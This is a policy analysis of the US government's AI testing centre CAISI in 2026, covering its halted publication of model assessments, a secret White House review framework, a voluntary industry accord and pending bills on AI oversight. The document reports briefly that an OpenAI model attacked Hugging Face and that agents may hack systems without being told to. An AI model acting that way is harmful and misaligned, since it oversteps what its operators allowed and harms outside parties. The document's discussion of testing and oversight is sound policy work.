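The unnamed sources told the Journal that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security a bigger role in evaluating models. The halt was supposed to last while the agencies implemented the order, but nobody reported an end date. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that "the entire administration is working closely together", which neither confirms nor denies the instruction. Senator Budd's letter is not independent confirmation, because he cites the same newspaper report.

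The sources also said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally, so a lack of testers doesn't explain why it stopped publishing reports. Transformer's sources, who said that summer that testing continued, were also unnamed.

CAISI's later publications mostly fit the account, except for its July assessment of GLM-5.2. Either the instruction did not cover Chinese open-weight models or officials allowed this report. A single report is too little to show a policy of permitting reports about Chinese models but not American ones, but such a policy would give readers a misleading picture of which models are risky. Even before June, the public learned little about unreleased American models. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

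NIST continued to publish advice on methods. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) came out as a draft on 7 August, during the halt. CAISI's 24 November draft on measuring uplift is open for comment until 22 February, according to NIST. Such documents describe how to run a test, but not how any particular model performed. By late November there was no sign that CAISI had resumed publishing model assessments.

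Some results that CAISI might once have published itself reached the public under the name of Scale AI, a company that does business with AI developers. Scale worked with CAISI on the chemistry benchmark DualChem, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on the benchmark's 600 questions. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. They usually answered a question even when they recognised that it might have a harmful use.

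Private testing did not obviously give CAISI more influence inside the government either. According to Transformer, CAISI staff seem to have tested an Anthropic model only days before the government restricted access to it, but their results had little effect on the decision. The decision came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

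On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish it and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

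Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were in Washington that day to review the text. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called it the "current draft", so "complete" may have meant complete enough to show the companies. More than a month later, the White House had still not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

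The companies that helped review the draft know what to expect, so the secrecy is hardest on other developers. A small company outside that group cannot tell whether its next model will be covered, how to prepare for the review or what it would have to hand over. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

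Five Democratic senators objected to the wider process on 3 August. By then the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. In a letter quoted by MeriTalk, the senators argued that customers who fear sudden disruptions from a "black-box" process may turn to Chinese models. They asked for public rules with a basis in law, and for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

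The restrictions on Anthropic also make the framework look less voluntary than its name implies. A developer can legally refuse the 30-day review, but it knows that the same government can cut off its foreign customers.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, tried to obtain the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 7 August it asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority. On 1 September it sued the cyber director's office, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House science office, as listed in its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it argued that the records' value "is measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review.

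The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the cyber director's office later wrote in a letter that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Information had the letter, so this refusal is better documented than the August reports of a plan to keep the framework private.

### Reporting to the White House

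Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told reporters that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

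Even while CAISI stays in NIST, an informal reporting line can determine which models staff test first, who sees the results and whether anyone publishes them. It may also leave fewer records for Congress to examine than a formal transfer would.

Some people think the arrangement could help. Staff who are closer to the president may get more attention and perhaps more money, which would matter to a centre that had little say over the Anthropic restrictions. Britain offers some support for this view. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI has continued to publish test results, so an institute can be close to political leaders and security agencies and still report publicly.

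The critics who spoke to the Associated Press (AP) worry about political control. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that the administration treats model safety as a national-security matter, which favours secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside. Critics also fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The AP report gives no example of the White House altering a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice while the results stay secret.

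### What to keep secret and what to publish

A detailed test report can help an attacker by revealing which model is best at breaking into a certain kind of system, or which prompt gets past the safeguards, before the developer has fixed the problem. Security agencies also know about methods of attack and weaknesses in government systems that they could not include in an open test. Budd, who wants CAISI to publish, credits the NSA with "world-class cybersecurity expertise". These are good reasons for the NSA to run some tests itself, particularly on cyberattacks, but weaker reasons for stopping a civilian body that also works on other dangers from publishing.

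Secrecy also protects the tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without becoming equally good at the underlying skill. However, this is a reason to hide the questions but not the scores. Developers may share more if the government promises to keep their secrets, as Trump's order allows. But the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

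The best argument for publication is that other people can check the work. When CAISI reported that Chinese models were falling further behind American ones, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared the claim with an independent index that showed a fairly steady gap. Readers could see that the trend depended on how it was measured. If the finding had gone only to officials, they might have used it to decide on export controls without hearing of the disagreement.

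Published results also help people who don't run their own tests. Budd cites CAISI's work on DeepSeek, which could inform businesses about security weaknesses before they built products on DeepSeek's models. The Associated Press compares this kind of testing to the work of the US road-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. The comparison is imperfect because crash reports don't help anyone cause crashes, and the road-safety agency can also set national standards.

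Publication makes it harder to change a finding quietly for political reasons, because anyone can compare the new version with the old one. Officials can still choose which findings to release, and they can still exaggerate them, as Lutnick did when he treated the DeepSeek results as a judgment on foreign AI in general.

The two sides are closer on most test results than the dispute suggests. CAISI could publish the scores, the number of attempts and the margins of error, keep the tasks private, and hold back details of an attack until the developer has fixed the flaw. It did something similar when it published DeepSeek's score on PortBench without releasing the tasks. Senator Budd asks in his letter for publication only "to the extent possible", which would allow this.

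The case for secrecy is much weaker for the voluntary framework. An attacker gains little from knowing how a company applies for a review or how long the government keeps its model. The exact threshold may be an exception, since a developer could tune a model to stay just below it, but the White House could withhold that number and publish the rest.

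## Arguments over keeping the expertise in government, and the proposals

Most people in the American debate agree that someone should test powerful AI models before release, but they disagree about who should do it. In 2026 members of Congress proposed strengthening CAISI, licensing private auditors, and requiring the NSA to review new models, while the White House asked companies to arrange their own audits. Supporters of a civilian testing body in government rely on five arguments. All five have some force, but several support a body with more money, independence or legal power than CAISI has now.

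### Who should pay for shared test methods

Economists call something a public good when many people can use it at once and its maker cannot easily charge them all. Test methods come close to this, which gives an argument for public money:

1. Once somebody has developed a test method, others can use it at almost no cost, and everybody gains when evaluators use the same one.
2. A company that pays for the method receives only a small part of the gain.
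3. Companies will therefore spend too little on shared methods, so government should pay for them.

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a reliable test for customer-service agents costs $3 million to develop and is worth $1 million to each of five developers and $5 million to their customers combined. The test is worth $10 million in all, but no developer would pay for it alone, and each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. The five could split the cost, but these rivals would have to agree on a test that makes some of their products look worse.

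There is some evidence of such a gap. Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight. They could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on tasks as simple as booking a flight.

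Companies and universities pay for some shared methods. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon wrote ExploitBench, and Scale AI published DualChem. Nobody seems to have measured how far this spending falls short. The argument also shows only that government should pay, which it could do through grants to universities. But permanent staff are better placed to maintain benchmarks, which lose their value as models improve or train on their questions, because a grant eventually runs out. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, favours this part of CAISI's work and wants the centre to concentrate on standards and on "what NIST is really good at", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

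The case for saving the money is stronger than it looks from the small sums involved. CAISI's $10 million appropriation is less than 1% of NIST's 2026 funding, excluding earmarks. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called the savings from dismissing the institute's experts "trivial" in the group's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025). But supporters of any small programme can say that, and the leading AI developers can afford to pay for tests of their own products. Government could charge them without letting them choose the tester. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, goes part of the way by giving CAISI licence fees on top of its appropriation, according to ArcaMax.

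### Whether a government tester is a more credible judge

A government institute's findings about a model should be more credible than those of the developer or a private evaluator, because the institute has no sales that depend on the result. The developer sells the model, and the private evaluator often sells its services to the developer.

The worry about payment has a precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies were paid by the banks that issued mortgage securities, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. But a government institute that sells nothing can still have something to gain from its results. The Trump administration wants American AI to dominate, and Lutnick used CAISI's results on DeepSeek to warn against foreign AI in general. White House officials also reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. A government institute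 deserves more trust than a private evaluator if it can publish results that its own ministers dislike, and CAISI apparently cannot do that now.

There is also a good case for private evaluation, because companies can pay market salaries and hire a chemist or a hacker quickly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the pro-verification group Fathom, argues that AI moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of independent verifiers would cope better. A supporter at the Carnegie Endowment, quoted on Capitol Releases, thinks third-party evaluation would build capacity quickly and show how developers use their models internally. Demand for outside evaluation is also growing. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory third-party testing (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Illinois became the first state to require annual independent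 audits of the most advanced models (Mondaq, *AI*, 2026).

Competition can also reward weak testing, because if a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, the easiest way to win the contract may be to ask for less access and find fewer problems. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and stop using them altogether. Licensing would help, but whoever grants the licences must be able to tell a careful test from a superficial one. Private evaluators could therefore take over much of the testing, but the government would still need experts, who would spend more of their time repeating a sample of the tests and checking the evaluators' methods.

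Government testers also face pressure from companies. Because developers control access, staff who embarrass a company may get its next model later or not at all. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. A critic could say the company finds the centre easy to deal with, but OpenAI may also want test results that customers will believe, or prefer one federal tester to several state ones.

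A legal right of access would remove the developer's main means of pressure. The institute could also publish the terms of each test so readers know what the developer withheld. Both remedies would also work for private evaluators, but those evaluators would still depend on developers for income. Company influence is therefore a better argument for giving government testers legal rights than for replacing them with private firms.

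### What the White House accord leaves for government testers

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that relies mainly on the companies' own controls and outside auditors. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also agreed to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways". Trump had asked for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

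Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if companies set up their own evaluation systems or hired outside evaluators. The answer depends on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks whether a system works as intended is looking for failures of control, such as an agent that attacks a website without being told to. That audit could miss the danger of a model that writes a working attack program when a user asks for one, because the model may be doing what its designers built it to do. CAISI and UK AISI measure this kind of danger with their cyber ranges and biology questions.

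Foreign models are another gap. The signatories are American companies, so nobody under the accord has to pay an auditor to examine DeepSeek's next release. An auditor hired by one company also has little reason to run the same test on its rivals' models, which makes the results hard to compare. Government testers could examine foreign models, run the same test on every company's models, and check the auditors' work. The companies may let their auditors test for more than the accord requires.

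But nobody has clearly given CAISI these tasks. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. The four leaders he named run national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the government's human resources agency. None comes from the Commerce Department, though Scott Kupor, who runs the human resources agency, could at least help with federal hiring.

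Critics worry that voluntary arrangements postpone binding rules. A politician who can point to a signed accord has less reason to pass a law, and a company gets credit for cooperation that it can withdraw when a test becomes inconvenient. A public institute makes this worse by giving the arrangement credibility. Trump's June executive order also relied on voluntary review.

Defenders can answer that binding rules need test methods and people who understand them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill to regulate the most advanced models, would give officials 180 days to complete three sets of rules, which they could hardly do without drawing on earlier voluntary work. The accord also has not stopped lawmakers from proposing compulsory tests. Shortly before the signing, Representative Josh Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act, which would require government reviews, and he introduced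 it on 10 November. But an introduced bill is far from becoming law, and nobody can know what Congress would have done without the accord.

### Company access and classified knowledge

The argument from national security has a different basis:

1. To judge whether a model would help an attacker, testers need the unreleased model and up-to-date knowledge of real weapons and attacks.
2. Developers control the model, and government keeps much of the knowledge secret.
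3. Only a government body can regularly bring the two together, so government needs its own testers.

Private evaluators could also do testing that involves secret information if they obtained clearances, as defence contractors already do. Gottheimer says that outside testers currently lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If he is right, that is a reason to keep government testers for now, but training and security vetting could change that within a few years.

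The argument also doesn't show that the testers should work at NIST. The NSA already has the classified information and staff cleared to use it. A bill from Gottheimer and his Republican co-sponsor, Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Energy Department has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Most of its national laboratories are government-owned but run by outside operators, who can pay more than the ordinary federal scale. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, exists to promote economic growth, and that aim could conflict with telling a company that its product is too dangerous to release.

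These are serious advantages for cyber and weapons tests. But an intelligence agency can publish little of what it learns, and it may want to use a software flaw that a civilian body would want to fix. It is also an awkward partner for foreign institutes, standards committees and companies outside the defence industry. A national laboratory would have fewer of these problems. Moving CAISI to either would delay its work, because the new parent would have to renegotiate agreements and some staff might not follow.

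Britain's example suggests that a civilian institute can get secret knowledge without moving elsewhere in government. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and, according to Transformer, appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, as interim director in September 2025. The American centre has an interagency group for classified work, so its difficulty seems to be its influence over decisions more than its place in government.

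Developers object that government tests would slow releases. A month's delay costs revenue, keeps useful tools from customers, and gives foreign competitors time to catch up. Under Gottheimer's bill, a review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. If every American release came 30 days later, the lead in public models would shrink to seven months, or to six with the extension. UK AISI's lowest estimate, which covers only cyber abilities, puts the lead at four months, and a 60-day delay would cut that in half.

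The loss could be smaller, since testers can work while the developer finishes its own checks. Developers could also keep using an unreleased model internally, unless the rules also covered internal use. Under the bill, they could release the model if the government missed its deadline, so a shortage of testers would weaken the review without lengthening it.

### Judging what companies say, and rebuilding lost expertise

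Whether or not governments test AI, they have to make decisions about it, such as which exports to allow, what to buy and how to respond to accidents. Most of the facts come from companies with a stake in those decisions, and a government without people who have the technical skill to check them has to rely on what the companies say.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a cautionary example from aviation. The US regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the plane's certification work. After two fatal crashes, an international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the regulator had not been sufficiently aware of the flight-control software involved.

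American officials rely on AI companies in a similar way. In July 2026 OpenAI itself disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Representative Jay Obernolte noted in a hearing covered by FedScoop. In November a cross-party group of House members formed a caucus that will help Congress assess the causes of AI incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. Without government experts, it would depend more on the industry contacts.

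Having experts is not enough if decision-makers don't consult them, which is an argument for giving them a defined place in decisions as well as keeping them. When the White House first discussed how to respond to Anthropic's Mythos, the participants included the cyber director, the treasury and commerce secretaries and several presidential aides, according to a Politico account cited by Transformer. The account does not list CAISI's director, who held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Obernolte adds that regulators of particular sectors could use CAISI's evaluations, so each would not have to build its own team.

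Supporters of keeping experts on staff, rather than hiring consultants when needed, argue that expertise takes years to rebuild but costs little to keep. If both are true, it makes sense for a government to keep the staff through quiet periods, much as a town keeps its fire brigade.

Rebuilding expertise in testing may not take years. The American institute was announced in November 2023 and took part in a joint test of an unreleased model in October 2024, less than a year later. Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that dismissals would be especially harmful because most of NIST's experts on catastrophic risks had only recently left the private sector. That also means NIST could recruit others from the same companies if the pay and leadership were attractive. Knowledge of AI models goes out of date quickly, so an expert who left three years ago may be less useful than a new recruit. The argument that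 expertise takes years to rebuild is stronger for standards work, where people need time to learn how the committees work, and for agreements with developers, which depend on trust.

A small institute can also lose a lot when one person leaves. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, had left by about the end of July 2026, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The director, Chris Fall, resigned that month. Christiano was the centre's best-known researcher, and he is harder than Fall to replace with somebody from elsewhere in government.

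### The proposals compared

The table compares the main bills. "Codification" in the last column means writing the centre into law, so that an administration cannot abolish it on its own.

| Proposal | Money for the public body | Duties of developers | Location | Hiring and pay | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 (House) | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | None new | NIST, with a study of a move | Limited number of "critical technical experts" | Codification |
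| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | – | None; voluntary standards | NIST | Wider authority to hire technical experts | Codification; audits of temporary fellows |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits | Commerce, outside NIST | Pay above the ordinary federal scale | Codification; commerce secretary appoints director |
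| FRONTIER Act (House) | None authorised | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders | New office in Commerce | No special authority | Commerce secretary appoints the official in charge |
| American AI Security Act (House) | – | NSA review before release | NSA, under Commerce rules | – | Intelligence agency does the testing |

None of these proposals was law at the end of November 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

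**H.R. 9363**, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do the most of any proposal to stabilize CAISI while changing its work the least. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call reports that Obernolte, its sponsor, called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on technical experts. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, later said she would have voted for the $100 million. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House procedural rule that barred the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

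At the rates IFP used to estimate CAISI's costs, $20 million would pay for about 44 technical staff and $100 million for about 220. The bill's $20 million would not fund even IFP's "limited" version of the centre, which needed $26 million. The $100 million would slightly exceed UK AISI's budget. Obernolte admitted that nobody yet knows exactly how much the centre needs.

The bill would prevent a commerce secretary from abolishing CAISI and might reassure recruits who fear that their jobs will disappear. But developers could still refuse a test, and decision-makers could still ignore the results. The study of moving CAISI to another Commerce office or to a separate agency in the department might later strengthen its position. By 17 September, none of the Science Committee's AI bills had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to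 combine them with other AI measures for a vote in December.

**The Future of AI Innovation Act** is the Senate's counterpart. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced it on 26 February 2026, and a version of it had passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024. The bill would require NIST to develop "red teams", which attack a system to find its weaknesses, and "blue teams", which defend it. It would also set up an international coalition on standards, according to MeriTalk. Its most unusual provision would let auditors check whether temporary fellows, such as engineers CAISI borrowed from AI companies, had worked on their employers' models. The bill's standards are voluntary, which is also the main weakness of H.R. 9363.

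**The Great American AI Act** would have changed more. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and report accidents to CAISI. They would also need audits twice a year. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that CAISI would license the auditors, in addition to its existing work on standards and foreign competitors.

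Under this arrangement, private auditors would do the routine checks and public experts would supervise them. CAISI would also get the funding and salaries to do so. But developers would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), CAISI would use audit reports and information that was public or voluntarily provided for its own assessments, which suggests a developer could still decline a government test. CAISI could also come to depend on licence fees from the auditors it supervises.

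Most Democrats and some conservatives opposed another part of the draft, a three-year block on state laws about the development of AI models. Their objections did the draft the most damage. Obernolte and Trahan divided it into separate bills instead of introducing it as one. H.R. 9363 kept the codification of CAISI but dropped most of the money.

**The FRONTIER Act**, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, took over the safety rules. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the duties would increase with the developer's size. The largest developers are those with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. These developers would each have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section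 Summary* (2026).

A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, or a final one 90 days, renewable on new findings. A developer that broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds.

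The act would therefore give test results legal consequences, which CAISI's findings now lack. Its weak point is the office of a new under secretary for AI security, who would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the incident reports. According to the LessWrong post, the act creates this office in one line of definitions, authorises no money for it and gives it no special hiring authority. The act does not mention CAISI. The developer could demand a hearing, in which the secretary would have to justify an emergency order. Without experts of his own, the secretary would have to rely on the verifier, whom the developer had hired.

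The sponsors have anticipated part of this problem. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the AI industry. Its reports should reveal a pattern of lenient verifiers, but they would be of little use to an official who has to decide within days whether to stop a model.

The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing models. Obernolte later hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group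 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published the full text ten days later. She may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) says that Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is likely to chair the committee responsible for the bill from January.

**The American AI Security Act** would solve the problem of access most directly, because developers could no longer refuse a review. They would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. The bill covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so it would leave other risks and general test methods to other bodies. It would also make the public more dependent on secret findings. It has been with the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence since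 it was introduced in November.

### Pay, hiring and tours of duty

All of these plans need people who can earn more elsewhere, and Kratsios's solution for CAISI is a short "tour of duty". In November, House Republicans proposed something similar for the cybersecurity agency CISA. Their BRIDGE AI Act would have CISA test a programme to bring in specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

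Short terms suit a field that changes quickly, and some researchers who would never make a career in government might come for two years. But short terms also increase turnover. If a new tester needs four months to learn the work, training takes up a sixth of a two-year term but only a fifteenth of a five-year term. A team of 40 would have to replace 20 people a year on two-year terms, compared with eight on five-year terms. The institute would therefore need some permanent staff who remember why a test works as it does and can train newcomers.

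Tours of duty also create the same conflict of interest as borrowing engineers from companies. The Senate's audits would catch some conflicts after they occur. A rule against testing a recent or future employer's model would prevent more of them, but because there are so few leading developers, it could leave some recruits with little to test.

Higher pay would help keep permanent staff. UK AISI's job advertisements in 2025 generally offered £65,000 to £145,000, made up of a civil-service salary and an allowance for technical skills. At $1.33 to the pound, the top figure is about $193,000, slightly below the $195,200 limit of the ordinary US government pay scale. Even so, UK AISI is much larger than CAISI.

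London salaries are lower than those in San Francisco, so a British researcher gives up less by joining the government. UK AISI also has early access to models, close links to the prime minister's office, and more money to create posts. The comparison suggests that CAISI needs better pay to compete with American companies, but that pay alone would not produce an institute like Britain's. A higher salary would not have kept Collin Burns, whom the White House removed as CAISI's director after four days. Researchers at the leading developers, whom CAISI most needs to attract, know that their own background could end a job there just as quickly.
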